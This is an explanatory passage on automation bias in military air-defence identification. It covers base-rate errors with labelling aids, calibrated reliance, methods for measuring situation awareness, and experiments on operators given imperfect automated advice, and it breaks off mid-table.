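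Imagine that the cruiser's crew follows 8,000 tracks during a deployment and that 5% of them, or 400, are hostile. An aid labels 95% of the hostile tracks "hostile", which makes 380. It also gives that label to 5% of the 7,600 friendly tracks, which makes another 380. A "hostile" label is therefore right only half the time. If H stands for a hostile track and L for the label, the calculation is:

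P(H | L) = (0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.5

The aid's maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, but so could the maker of a program that labelled every track friendly. An officer who hears "95% accurate" and concludes that track 1234 is almost certainly hostile is neglecting the base rate, the proportion of all tracks that are hostile. Doctors make the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening in a group where 1% of women have the disease. If the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer, yet physicians often put the figure close to 80%.

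"Friendly" labels present the opposite problem. The aid gives 7,240 of them, and only 20, or one in 362, are wrong. An operator who checked them all would find almost no errors for hours, and Bainbridge thought people could not keep up that kind of watching.

Suppose the crew gets a second aid that is just as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Of the 380 hostile tracks that the first aid labelled correctly, the second also labels 95%, or 361, as hostile. Of the 380 friendly tracks that the first aid mislabelled as hostile, the second mislabels only 5%, or 19. So when both aids label a track hostile, they are right 95% of the time. A second screen that only displays the first aid's label does not make that label more likely to be correct.

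| Evidence that the track is hostile | Hostile tracks | Friendly tracks | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label from one aid | 380 | 380 | 50% |
| The same label from a second, independent aid | 361 | 19 | 95% |
| The same label on a second screen fed by the first aid | 380 | 380 | 50% |
| The same label from a second aid that shares half of the first aid's false alarms | 361 | about 195 | about 65% |

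The last row is closer to real equipment. Two manufacturers may write completely different programs, but if both programs query the same broken transponder, both may label the same friendly aircraft hostile. In this row, the shared fault causes 190 of each aid's 380 false alarms. The second aid repeats all of those and, by chance, about five of the first aid's other 190.

A network makes it hard to see which row applies. The cruiser's aid labels track 1234 hostile, and Link 16 carries the label to the destroyer and then to the air operations centre. The destroyer's threat-ranking program moves the track to the top of its list because of the label. A staff officer ashore now sees a hostile symbol from two ships and a high threat ranking, and may take these for three independent findings. When the officer calls the destroyer to confirm, a sailor there reads the label off the screen, which sounds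 like a fourth. The chance that the aircraft is hostile is still 50%. Software can make the same mistake, which engineers call data incest. If the cruiser's fusion program receives its own label back over the network and treats it as new evidence, it will calculate a 95% chance.

People can also repeat a label without independently confirming it. An officer who looks at the radar only after seeing the word "hostile" is likely to start from that label, as Endsley warned, so the officer's agreement is weaker evidence than that of someone who judged the track first.

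One independent report can outweigh any number of copies of another report. Suppose the carrier's air controller, who works from the flight schedule, is also right 95% of the time and reports that the aircraft is friendly. The chance that it is hostile falls from 50% to 5%, no matter how many screens still show the hostile symbol. A crew that wants corroboration should therefore ask other crews what they based their identification on, because crews that agree may only be repeating the same report.

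The answer also depends on the 5% base rate. During a raid in which half of all tracks are hostile, the first aid's "hostile" label alone is right 95% of the time. An aid trained on exercises, where hostile aircraft are common, might label too many tracks hostile on an ordinary patrol. In an online experiment with a disease-screening tool, von Felten and colleagues found that training data with too many cases of a rare disease made it harder for people to judge when to rely on the tool.

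### Calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means following an aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Many researchers have instead measured trust, usually with a questionnaire. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Trust is a general attitude towards the aid, while calibration depends on what a person does in each case. Someone may distrust an aid but have to use it, or trust it highly because it usually agrees with them.

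Averages hide this difference even when people's trust matches the aid's reliability. Suppose an aid labels 100 tracks as friendly or hostile and gets 80 right. Two officers each report 80% trust in it, and each accepts 80 of its labels and reverses the other 20. The first reverses only the wrong labels, so all 100 tracks end up correctly identified. The second reverses labels without regard to the evidence. On average, 16 of those 20 labels were correct and four were wrong, so only 68 tracks end up correctly identified, compared with 80 if the officer had accepted every label. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of how often the officers agreed with the aid would show any difference between them.

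To find out who is calibrated, an experimenter has to record each person's judgement before showing the advice. If the two already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid. The informative cases are disagreements in which one of them is right. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for these, which 10 of the 22 studies in the review apply:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switched to the correct answer.
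- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person kept the correct answer.

A perfectly calibrated officer would score 1 on both scores. One who always obeyed the aid would score 1 and 0, and one who always ignored it would score 0 and 1. Raising or lowering the officers' average trust would improve one score and worsen the other. To raise both, the officers need to be able to tell good advice from bad, for example by seeing the IFF reply next to the label. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the aid's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it.

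Trust ratings are still useful because people who can choose whether to use an aid tend to switch off one they distrust. The newer measures also have weak support for military use. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and that few followed how reliance develops over time. The newer measures also rely on people recording a first opinion before they look at the screen, which an officer in combat does not do.

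### Does the term "automation bias" blame the operator?

Critics object that the term "automation bias" blames operators for behaving reasonably. The armed forces buy an aid, train people to use it and give them too little time to check it. An officer who accepts 99 correct labels from the aid is considered efficient, but is called "biased" for accepting the hundredth in the same way when it is wrong. The same objection applies to "complacency", because an operator with many displays has to neglect some of them, and it makes sense to neglect those that are rarely wrong. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued around 2000 that nobody should call operators complacent without first working out how often an ideal monitor would have checked the display. An ideal monitor may not check very often when "friendly" labels are wrong only one time in 362.

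In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker make a related criticism of their own field. They apply Bainbridge's idea that a solution can make a problem worse to the field's standard remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation. For example, a procedure that requires officers to confirm every label gives them no more time, but it gives an inquiry grounds to blame them.

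Defenders of the term reply that it describes what people do without assigning blame. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to organisations and designers as well as users. They contrast the U.S. Army's management of Patriot, which they consider biased towards the system, with the Navy's management of its Aegis combat system, which they consider biased towards the human. They also cite the British Post Office scandal, in which 736 people who ran local post offices faced wrongful prosecution because of a faulty accounting system. The people who trusted the computer in that case were mainly managers and prosecutors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. This variation suggests that the bias is not only a personal failing. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings also weaken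 the case for blaming operators. If experts make these errors despite training and warnings, designers and commanders should expect and plan for them.

The reply suits research better than accident inquiries, where a finding of "bias" easily becomes a finding of fault. Investigators could avoid this by asking whether the operator had evidence against the aid and time to use it. The sailors on Gettysburg did not know that their IFF had failed and had nothing to check it against, so "bias" would be the wrong word on that point. The American think tank CNAS (2017) likewise attributed Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 to both human and machine failures.

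Lawmakers have adopted the concept of automation bias without settling who should act on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, requires providers of high-risk AI to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of this bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls this recognition of human fallibility vague. A provider could try to meet the requirement with a warning in the manual. However, instructions are among the remedies that Parasuraman and Manzey found did not work.

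## How situation awareness is measured

An officer who wrongly believes that a track is hostile looks much like one who has identified it correctly. An experimenter can find out which of them understands the situation by questioning them, asking someone who watched them, or recording what they do and where they look.

Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, writes that new military equipment commonly has to maintain or improve situation awareness (SA), but that operational testing has no standard way of measuring it. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 earlier systematic reviews and counted 38 tools for measuring SA. Researchers had used 26 of them on healthcare staff but only nine on pilots. For most of the 38, there was little evidence that they measure SA rather than something related to it,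 such as confidence or workload.

### From a task analysis to a question

Before testing SA, an analyst has to decide what the person being tested ought to know. Endsley's procedure for this is goal-directed task analysis. The analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires. The analyst then sorts this information into the three levels of SA and writes questions about it.

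One goal of a tactical action officer is to protect the carrier without shooting down friendly aircraft. To meet it, the officer must decide whether to engage track 1234, warn it or leave it alone. The officer needs to know how the aircraft is flying and whether it has answered the IFF query, whether these facts fit an attack or a return to the carrier, and how soon the aircraft will arrive. These needs lead to questions such as the following.

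| Level | Sample question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What was the result of the last IFF query to track 1234: a friendly reply, no reply, or no query sent? | The simulator's record |
| Comprehension | Does the flight of track 1234 fit an attack on the carrier, a return to it, or neither? | Experts who know the whole scenario and agree on the answer beforehand |
| Projection | If nothing changes course or speed, which tracks will be within 10 miles of the carrier in two minutes? | A calculation from positions and speeds |

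When a question names track 1234, the officer learns that the track matters. Examiners can avoid this by first asking the officer to mark every contact on a blank map, then asking about the marks.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used the same kind of analysis to write 91 yes-or-no questions for a simulated cockpit. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) One perception question was whether a certain fuel pump was on. A comprehension question was whether the fuel in a tank was increasing, which participants could answer only if they knew which pumps were running and how those pumps worked together. A projection question was whether the tank would go outside its limits within 30 seconds.

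Although the marking is objective, the choice of questions depends on the analyst. Moens and colleagues note that the published guidance on the task analysis is vague, so two analysts may write different tests for the same job. They recommend that researchers always publish their questions.

### Freezing the simulation

A freeze probe is a test in which a simulation stops, the screens go blank and participants answer questions about the situation. The best known is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed for fighter pilots in the late 1980s. In SAGAT, the simulation stops at a moment participants cannot predict. They answer a random selection of questions on a computer, which compares their answers with the state of the simulation when it stopped. The simulation then continues.

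According to the published guidance that Moens and colleagues collected, experimenters should:

- give participants three to five practice runs
- wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, and leave three to six minutes between freezes
- freeze each scenario at least two or three times, for no more than two minutes each time
- ask about 10 to 15 questions per freeze, covering all three levels
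- analyse the levels separately

The last rule matters because a display can improve one level of situation awareness while worsening another. If a new display helps a crew notice more aircraft but makes it harder to predict where the aircraft will go, the total score may stay the same.

SAGAT's main strength is that participants answer before they know how the scenario ends, and an examiner can check the answers. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues reviewed 17 techniques for use in command and control and found that SAGAT had some of the best supporting evidence. In one combat simulation, pilots who could report on an enemy aircraft during a freeze were three times more likely to shoot it down later. In another study, four fighter pilots got very similar average scores in two sets of trials, with correlations between .92 and .99, though a sample of four is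 weak evidence. SAGAT requires a simulator and long preparation, and it can't be used in a real air battle because the action can't be paused.

### Asking questions while the work continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic controllers, measures SA without freezing the simulation. The controller's telephone rings while the displays stay on, and a caller asks a question such as which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to pick up indicates workload, and the time taken to answer correctly indicates SA. A controller who knows the answer replies immediately, one who knows where to find it replies a little later, and one who has lost track of the traffic has to search for the answer.

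Unlike SAGAT, this scoring gives credit for knowing where to find information. It suits the distributed view of SA, in which a person does not have to remember information that a display reliably holds.

The method has two weaknesses. A busy controller may leave the telephone ringing until things calm down, so the questions tend to come at the easiest moments. A question can also change the awareness it is meant to measure. If a caller asks the destroyer's officer whether track 1234 has answered the IFF query, the officer may check for the first time and discover the mistake.

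### Ratings by participants and observers

Questionnaires are much cheaper. The most popular is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990 for designers of aircrew systems. After a trial, participants rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation (how unstable, complex and variable it was), four concern the attention that they could supply (such as their alertness and spare mental capacity), and three concern their understanding (the quantity and quality of the information, and how familiar the situation was). The experimenter adds up each group and combines the sums:

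SA = U − (D − S)

U stands for understanding, D for demand and S for supply. The lowest possible score is −14 and the highest is 46.

Suppose two officers each have a score of 15 for understanding and 20 for supply. The first had a quiet watch and rates demand at 10, which gives 15 − (10 − 20) = 25. The second had a busy watch and rates demand at 18, which gives 17. The second officer's score is eight points lower even if both knew the same things. This may help explain why several studies have found SART scores correlate with ratings of workload.

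A bigger problem is that people do not know what they have missed. The destroyer's officer feels sure about track 1234 and would probably report a good understanding of the situation. People also tend to rate their SA highly after a success and forget periods when they were confused.

The Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA), which Barry McGuinness developed for military command and control, compares what people know with what they think they know. Participants judge statements about the situation true or false and rate their confidence in each answer. In one study that Moens and colleagues cite, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their QUASA answers but got fewer of them right. SART may therefore be more useful as a measure of confidence than of situation awareness. Confidence is still important to measure in officers who can order a missile launch.

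Observers can rate SA instead. In the Situation Awareness Behavioural Rating Scale (SABARS), experts watch an infantry platoon leader during a field exercise and score 28 kinds of behaviour from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The exercise does not have to stop, and a study of 14 infantry personnel found that SABARS scores rose with SAGAT scores. But observers can rate only what they see. An officer who reports promptly and gives clear orders may look well informed while acting on a mistaken identification. People may also follow the rules more closely when watched. Moens and colleagues found that observers rating several skills of healthcare staff often agreed less about SA than about the other skills.

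### Scoring an interview

Stanton and colleagues' propositional networks, which they first used to describe the knowledge needed on a frigate, can also produce a score. The analyst builds a network from each participant's interview and compares it with an expert's. A hit is an item that appears in both networks, a miss is an item that the participant left out, and a false alarm is an item that only the participant mentioned. A correct rejection is an error that the participant avoided. The sensitivity index is the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct rejections:

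SI = ½ × [hits ÷ (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)]

Suppose the expert's network has 20 items and the analyst counts 12 possible errors. An officer who mentions 14 of the items and makes three of the errors scores ½ × (0.70 + 1 − 0.25) = 0.725. An officer who says nothing scores 0.5, and so does one who mentions every item and makes every error.

This interview method lets people describe a situation in their own words, which helps when nobody could have written the questions in advance. However, it depends on memory, and the interviews take a long time to analyze. The number of errors a person could have made has no natural limit, so the analyst has to set a maximum, and the score depends on that choice.

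### Watching how a team responds to a change

A team's SA is harder to test than an individual's because it may depend on what members tell each other. One approach, suggested by Saner and colleagues' work on shared SA, is to give every member the same SAGAT questions and compare their answers. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, most techniques designed for teams instead assess awareness from how the team responds to a change in its task or surroundings.

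If an experimenter cut Link 16 between the cruiser and the destroyer, as Cooke and Gorman's account suggests, observers would record who noticed the outage, who told whom, what the crews did and how long this took. Nobody would have to stop work, the ships could be hundreds of miles apart, and the test would measure something a commander cares about.

The result can be hard to interpret, though. A crew that routinely checks every hostile label by voice may save track 1234 without noticing the outage. Another crew may notice the outage immediately but decide that a missile closing on the carrier is more urgent. The method also tests awareness only of the changes the experimenter introduces.

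### Eye movements and other physiological signals

An eye tracker records where people look, for how long and in what order, without interrupting them. It can show that an officer never looked at the IFF reply, but a glance at the reply doesn't prove that the officer took it in. Drivers sometimes look straight at a hazard and fail to notice it. Eye tracking therefore provides evidence mostly about perception, and little about what a person understands or expects.

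Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 25 articles that compared physiological signals with a direct test of SA. Test scores were related to eye movements that people consciously control, such as how long they looked at something, but the results were uneven. Of ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. The evidence on heart activity was mixed. The few studies of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, all found a relationship with SA scores.

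Smith and colleagues tried to predict SA scores from physiological signals. They recruited 31 people, few of them pilots, to watch gauges, supervise an autopilot, change radio frequencies and move fuel between tanks in a 24-minute simulation. They froze the simulation 12 times, and each time participants answered 18 questions from a set of 91. Participants wore six kinds of sensor, which recorded EEG, blood oxygen at the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating.

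The researchers measured their success with Q², the share of variation in scores that a model predicts in data not used to fit it. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model using data from all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Six single-sensor models, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
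| EEG and eye-tracking models, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Smith and colleagues also shuffled the SA scores at random and fitted the first two kinds of model again. Q² fell below zero on average, so the signals contained information about SA. But even the best model left about half of the variation in SA scores unexplained, and the researchers caution that the predictions may not yet be accurate enough for software that adapts to its operator.

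The figures may also overstate how well the models would work on a new operator. Every participant contributed data to both fitting and testing the models. Each score was an average over three consecutive trials, so some scores used for testing shared answers with scores used for fitting. A navy would need to test the models on new people and tasks before using them to monitor its watch officers.

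The destroyer's officer, who is confident and wrong, shows how much the choice of method matters.

| Method | What it would probably record about this officer |
|---|---|
| SAGAT | A wrong answer about the aircraft's identity, and probably about what it will do next |
| SPAM | A quick but wrong answer, whose response time does not count |
| SART | A high score, because the officer feels well informed |
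| SABARS | Good marks for prompt reports and clear orders |
| Interview and network | Use of "identity" and "threat", the same items that a correct officer would mention |
| Response to a link outage | Whether the crew noticed the outage and checked the label by voice |
| Eye tracking | Whether the officer looked at anything besides the label |

### The Brunel comparison

Salmon and colleagues compared SAGAT, SART and scored interviews in a simulated command post at Brunel University in London. The participants were 20 undergraduates, 13 women and seven men, with an average age of 30. Each played a commander planning an operation in a town, using the university's campus as the map. As reports from simulated agents in the field appeared on a large screen, participants had to mark tall buildings, roads, sensitive areas and hostile areas, as well as events such as a sniper, a bomb and a fire.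 The researchers compared their markers with the 25 on an expert's map of the same scenario. On average, participants got 85.4% right.

The experimenters froze the task at random points, blanked the screens and asked questions worth 24 points in all. Perception questions covered, for example, the number and location of schools, helicopters and enemy forces. A comprehension question was where civilians would be hardest to evacuate, and projection questions covered possible routes to target areas. After the task, participants filled in SART and a workload questionnaire and answered the interview questions.

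The average SAGAT score was 11.35 out of 24, with individual scores from 5 to 19. Participants averaged 7 points for perception, 3.95 for comprehension and only 0.40 for projection, where nobody scored more than 1. On SART, the average was 13.5 for understanding, 13.9 for demand and 20.15 for supply, which gives:

13.5 − (13.9 − 20.15) = 13.5 + 6.25 = 19.75

People with higher SAGAT scores tended to make more accurate maps, with a correlation of .66 for the total score and .69 for comprehension alone. Neither SART nor the interview scores correlated significantly with accuracy, and none of the three methods correlated significantly with another. Salmon and colleagues concluded that the methods were measuring different things. Their own group had often used the interview method, so they had no obvious reason to favour this result. They suggested that the students were unfamiliar with such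 interviews and that better questions might help.

Twenty people are enough to detect a strong relationship but not to measure it precisely. The true correlation between SAGAT and accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about .3 to .85. With this sample size, a correlation must reach about .44 to be statistically significant. The largest correlation between the SAGAT and SART scores was .375, so a moderate relationship between the two could exist without reaching significance. The study therefore gives better evidence that SAGAT was related to performance than that the other methods were unrelated to it.

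The task may have favoured SAGAT too, because the map and many of the questions concerned the same buildings, roads and enemy positions. Simple memory for the map does not fully explain the result, however, since perception scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy. The participants were students doing a planning exercise with information the researchers had prepared, and 18 of the 20 got at least 80% of the map right. Results might differ for serving officers in a fast air battle.

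Studies of more experienced people have also found that SART scores do not correlate with SAGAT scores. Salmon and colleagues cite a 1998 study of fighter pilots in which the two were unrelated. In a simulator of a North American air defence centre, Jones and Endsley compared SAGAT, questions asked during the task, and SART. All three distinguished an easy scenario from a hard one, but only SAGAT and the questions correlated with each other. Methods that test people's knowledge may therefore have more in common with each other than with methods in which people rate how much they know.

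### Memory, interruption and Endsley's review

The largest body of evidence for SAGAT comes from its inventor, Endsley. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), she examined 243 studies that used SAGAT, SPAM or related tests. She calculated how often each test detected a difference in SA that theory predicted, for example between two displays or between experts and novices. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed her procedure. SPAM did so in 64% of the studies that used it.

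These percentages are hard to interpret because they assume that the predicted differences existed. If a new display did not improve SA, a good test should find no improvement, but the review would count this against the test. Journals may also be less likely to publish studies that find no difference, which would make both tests look better.

Critics of SAGAT have long argued that it measures memory. An officer with a good display has little reason to memorise the altitude of every aircraft, and so loses marks when asked about it with the screen blank. Endsley found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which is evidence against the idea that people do well on SAGAT simply because they have good memories. It does not fully answer the objection, because two officers with equally good memories may differ in how much they choose to rely on the display instead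 of memorising. Endsley can reply that an officer who has to look up an approaching aircraft's identity is not yet aware of that identity. This is a disagreement about what SA is, so a correlation between SAGAT scores and memory cannot settle it.

The other dispute is about interruption. In Endsley's review, none of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT's freezes harmed performance or increased workload, but six of 15 found such effects for SPAM, even though its designers meant it to be less intrusive. One explanation is that people must answer SPAM's questions while they continue their task, whereas a freeze stops the task. The psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods had raised a different concern, that the questions may prompt people to remember things or make those things seem more important. An officer asked about IFF replies during one freeze, for example, may watch them more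 closely for the rest of the trial. This would not harm performance and might improve it, so Endsley's evidence does not rule it out.

Moens and colleagues, whose meta-review covered at least 477 studies, call SAGAT the current gold standard. They add that the main evidence for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, which raises doubts about independence, although many different researchers carried out the underlying studies. They also mention the criticism that a synthesis that selects statistically significant results can overestimate how well a test predicts performance. For example, if a researcher separately tests ten SAGAT questions that are unrelated to performance, each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will appear to predict performance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

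### Do people with better scores perform better?

Bakdash and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory conducted a meta-analysis of how ten measures of SA correlate with performance, using 678 results from 77 papers. The average correlation was .26, so differences in SA scores accounted for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −.15 to .60. The Brunel correlation of .66 is above that range. Bakdash and colleagues concluded that a change that improves SA may not improve performance enough to matter, and that the major theories of SA may need revising.

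A later meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive relationship between SA and task performance. This may not contradict the Army's result, since researchers often call a correlation of about .3 moderate. Of the factors that might affect SA, task type was the most strongly related to it, so a result from a driving simulator may not apply to an air operations centre.

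A low correlation between SA and performance can have causes other than a weak effect of SA. An officer may understand the situation but have no missiles left, or misread it and still be right to hold fire. Measurement error also lowers correlations. If the true correlation were .40, and the tests of SA and performance had reliabilities of .6 and .7 (where 1 means no random error), researchers would observe only .40 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about .26. But they can't assume that measurement error explains a low correlation. A navy that wants a new display to prevent mistaken shootdowns should count these mistakes in its trials as well as measure SA.

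### When the team is dispersed and nobody knows the truth

In their review of 17 techniques for measuring SA, Salmon and colleagues said that a technique for command and control should work at several locations at once, cover both individuals and teams, and work in real time. No existing technique met all three requirements, so they recommended combining several, for instance a freeze probe adapted to these settings, performance measures, self-ratings and observers.

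Freezing is the hardest method to adapt to an exercise with real forces. In a simulator, one command stops everything. In a live exercise, the examiners would have to stop the cruiser, the destroyer and the air operations centre at the same moment, blank all their displays and keep the crews from talking, while the fighter overhead kept burning fuel. If the destroyer stopped 30 seconds after the cruiser, its crew might receive the correction about track 1234 in that time, and the examiners would wrongly conclude that the two crews had understood the same moment differently.

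Infantry researchers have tried two ways around this. In the "St Peter" technique, they question soldiers whom the exercise has just declared dead. Soldiers with poor SA may die sooner in the exercise, so the survivors, who may know more, are not questioned. In the "Angel of Death" technique, they choose soldiers at random, declare them dead and question them. This removes that bias but takes people away from the team under study. Examiners could also wait for a quiet moment, but they would then learn little about SA when the crew is busy.

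Scoring is also harder when the team is dispersed. Suppose the destroyer's officer calls track 1234 hostile because the destroyer's screen labels it that way. The officer has read the display correctly but is wrong about the aircraft. An examiner who has only a record of the aircraft's true identity cannot tell whether the officer misread the screen or the network failed to deliver the correction. The examiner therefore also needs a record of what each crew's equipment displayed at the time. A better screen layout might prevent a misreading, but it would not correct a false label.

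Outside a simulator, there may be no record of the true situation. After an exercise, there may be nobody who knows exactly where every aircraft was, and during real operations the identity of a contact may stay uncertain for days. Salmon and colleagues concluded from the Brunel experiment that SAGAT works best where analysts can define the relevant facts in advance, and that interviews may suit other settings better if researchers can improve the questions. Examiners can also ask officers about evidence whose source can be checked. They may not know whether a distant aircraft is hostile, but they can find out which ship first labelled it, how old the last IFF reply is and whether a second sensor has detected it, and then test whether the officer knows these facts.

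## Laboratory experiments on operators given imperfect advice

To learn how people respond to wrong advice, researchers build aids that are deliberately wrong some of the time. Participants usually do a task both with and without the aid, or a separate group does it without. The researchers then compare how people perform without the aid, with the aid when it is right, and with the aid when it is wrong.

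### Wrong facts and wrong recommendations

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) studied a task close to the work of a command post. In a "sensor to shooter" simulation, eighteen people had to decide quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only organised the relevant information. Three others recommended decisions, and the most automated of these gave a single best answer. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

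Reliable aids made decisions faster. In the 80% condition, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when it came as a recommendation than when it came as information, probably because someone who receives only facts still has to work out the choice and may notice a fact that does not fit. In the 60% condition, both kinds of aid did harm. This agrees with research showing that people often keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even though they would do better to ignore it.

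Whether an aid is worth having depends on how often it is wrong as well as on how much harm it does then. Suppose an officer working alone identifies 85% of tracks correctly. With a decision aid, the officer identifies 95% correctly when the aid is right and 50% when it is wrong. With an information aid, the figures are 92% and 75%. If r is the aid's reliability, the officer's overall accuracy is:

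Decision aid: 0.95r + 0.50(1 − r)

Information aid: 0.92r + 0.75(1 − r)

The information aid is better than no aid if it is right more than about 59% of the time, while the decision aid has to be right more than about 78% of the time. If the two are equally reliable, the decision aid is better only above about 89%. The percentages are invented, but they show how an experimenter could reach opposite conclusions about which aid is better by testing both at 80% reliability and at 95%. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which a navy would not do.

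Other experiments on military tasks found a similar difference. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared aids for identifying aircraft. Some participants received information about an aircraft's status and others received a recommendation. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information. Mary Cummings studied operators who had to choose which Tomahawk missile in flight to redirect to an urgent new target. Those who received a computer's recommendation decided faster, but some accepted it when it was wrong.

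Wrong automated advice can also mislead professional pilots. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder of pilots whose aircraft were icing up. One aid indicated whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. With either aid, pilots responded correctly more often when it was right but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, especially if it had recommended a response. Many followed the wrong advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that it did not fit.

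Automation can impair performance even when it makes no mistakes. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes pilots who flew and monitored instruments by hand while a computer helped with targeting. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In another, the computer also released the weapon. Pilots tracked more accurately with either kind of help than without it, but responded more slowly to the monitoring task when the computer released the weapon. Automating weapon release apparently did not free their attention for their other tasks.

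### The same reliability, different mistakes

Two aids that are wrong equally often can still affect people differently, because one may raise false alarms and the other may miss real threats. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested this in two experiments with student pilots, 12 of them in the first. The pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor inside a rectangle, as a substitute for flying. They also watched a small traffic display with an alert for aircraft that would come within three miles.

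The alert was right about 60 of the 80 aircraft in each condition. In the first experiment, it made 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts. In the second, it made 16 false alarms and missed 4 conflicts.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were right | 36 of 46 (78%) | 42 of 58 (72%) |
| Silences that were right | 24 of 34 (71%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |

In the second experiment, pilots had less reason to believe an alert but more reason to assume they were safe when there was none. Wickens and Colcombe call acting on an alert compliance, and trusting the absence of one reliance. Compliance fell as false alarms became more common, but the pilots' tracking improved, probably because they no longer had to keep searching the traffic display for missed conflicts. They also distinguished conflicts from safe passes more accurately.

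This result gives only limited support to designers who prefer false alarms to misses, because more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were real conflicts, a far higher base rate than most crews encounter. In some air traffic control systems, more than half of the alerts are false.

In Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, trained controllers detected conflicts sooner and more accurately with reliable automation than by hand. Their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. It was slightly worse when the automation missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, although that difference was only marginally significant.

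### Who checks, and who looks without seeing

To find out why people accept a wrong answer, researchers need to record more than their final decisions. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin did this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When the system fails, an aid displays a diagnosis. To check it, the operator has to click on two to four readings, each visible for only 10 seconds. The researchers therefore know exactly what each person looked at before accepting the diagnosis.

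In two of the group's earlier studies, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Only a minority of the participants who had opened all of these readings made the mistake. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training checked less than those who had.

Manzey and colleagues then gave 56 engineering students no aid or one of three. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions to take, and the third carried out those actions itself once the student agreed. Students performed better and reported less workload with an aid than without one, and the size of these benefits depended on how much the aid did. Those who had used the third aid had trouble returning to manual control. But students were about as prone to complacency, and to accepting a wrong diagnosis, with one aid as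 with another, which contradicts the expectation that more automation would make both worse. Even the simplest of these aids gave a finished answer, unlike Rovira's information aid, so the three may have been too similar to show a difference.

In a second experiment, a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a period of correct advice did. Some participants accepted a wrong diagnosis because they had stopped checking early. Others saw a reading that contradicted the diagnosis but decided to believe the aid, and a third group opened the right reading but apparently did not take it in. Making the IFF reply on track 1234 easier to find would mainly help an officer who had stopped checking, since an officer who has seen "no reply" and assumes that the transponder is broken already has the information.

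### The general pattern, and how firm it is

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it takes over more of a given function or also takes over later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the data. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the result. A value of +1 means every increase in automation went with a higher result, −1 means every increase went with a lower result, and 0 means no consistent trend.

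| Result | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.51 |
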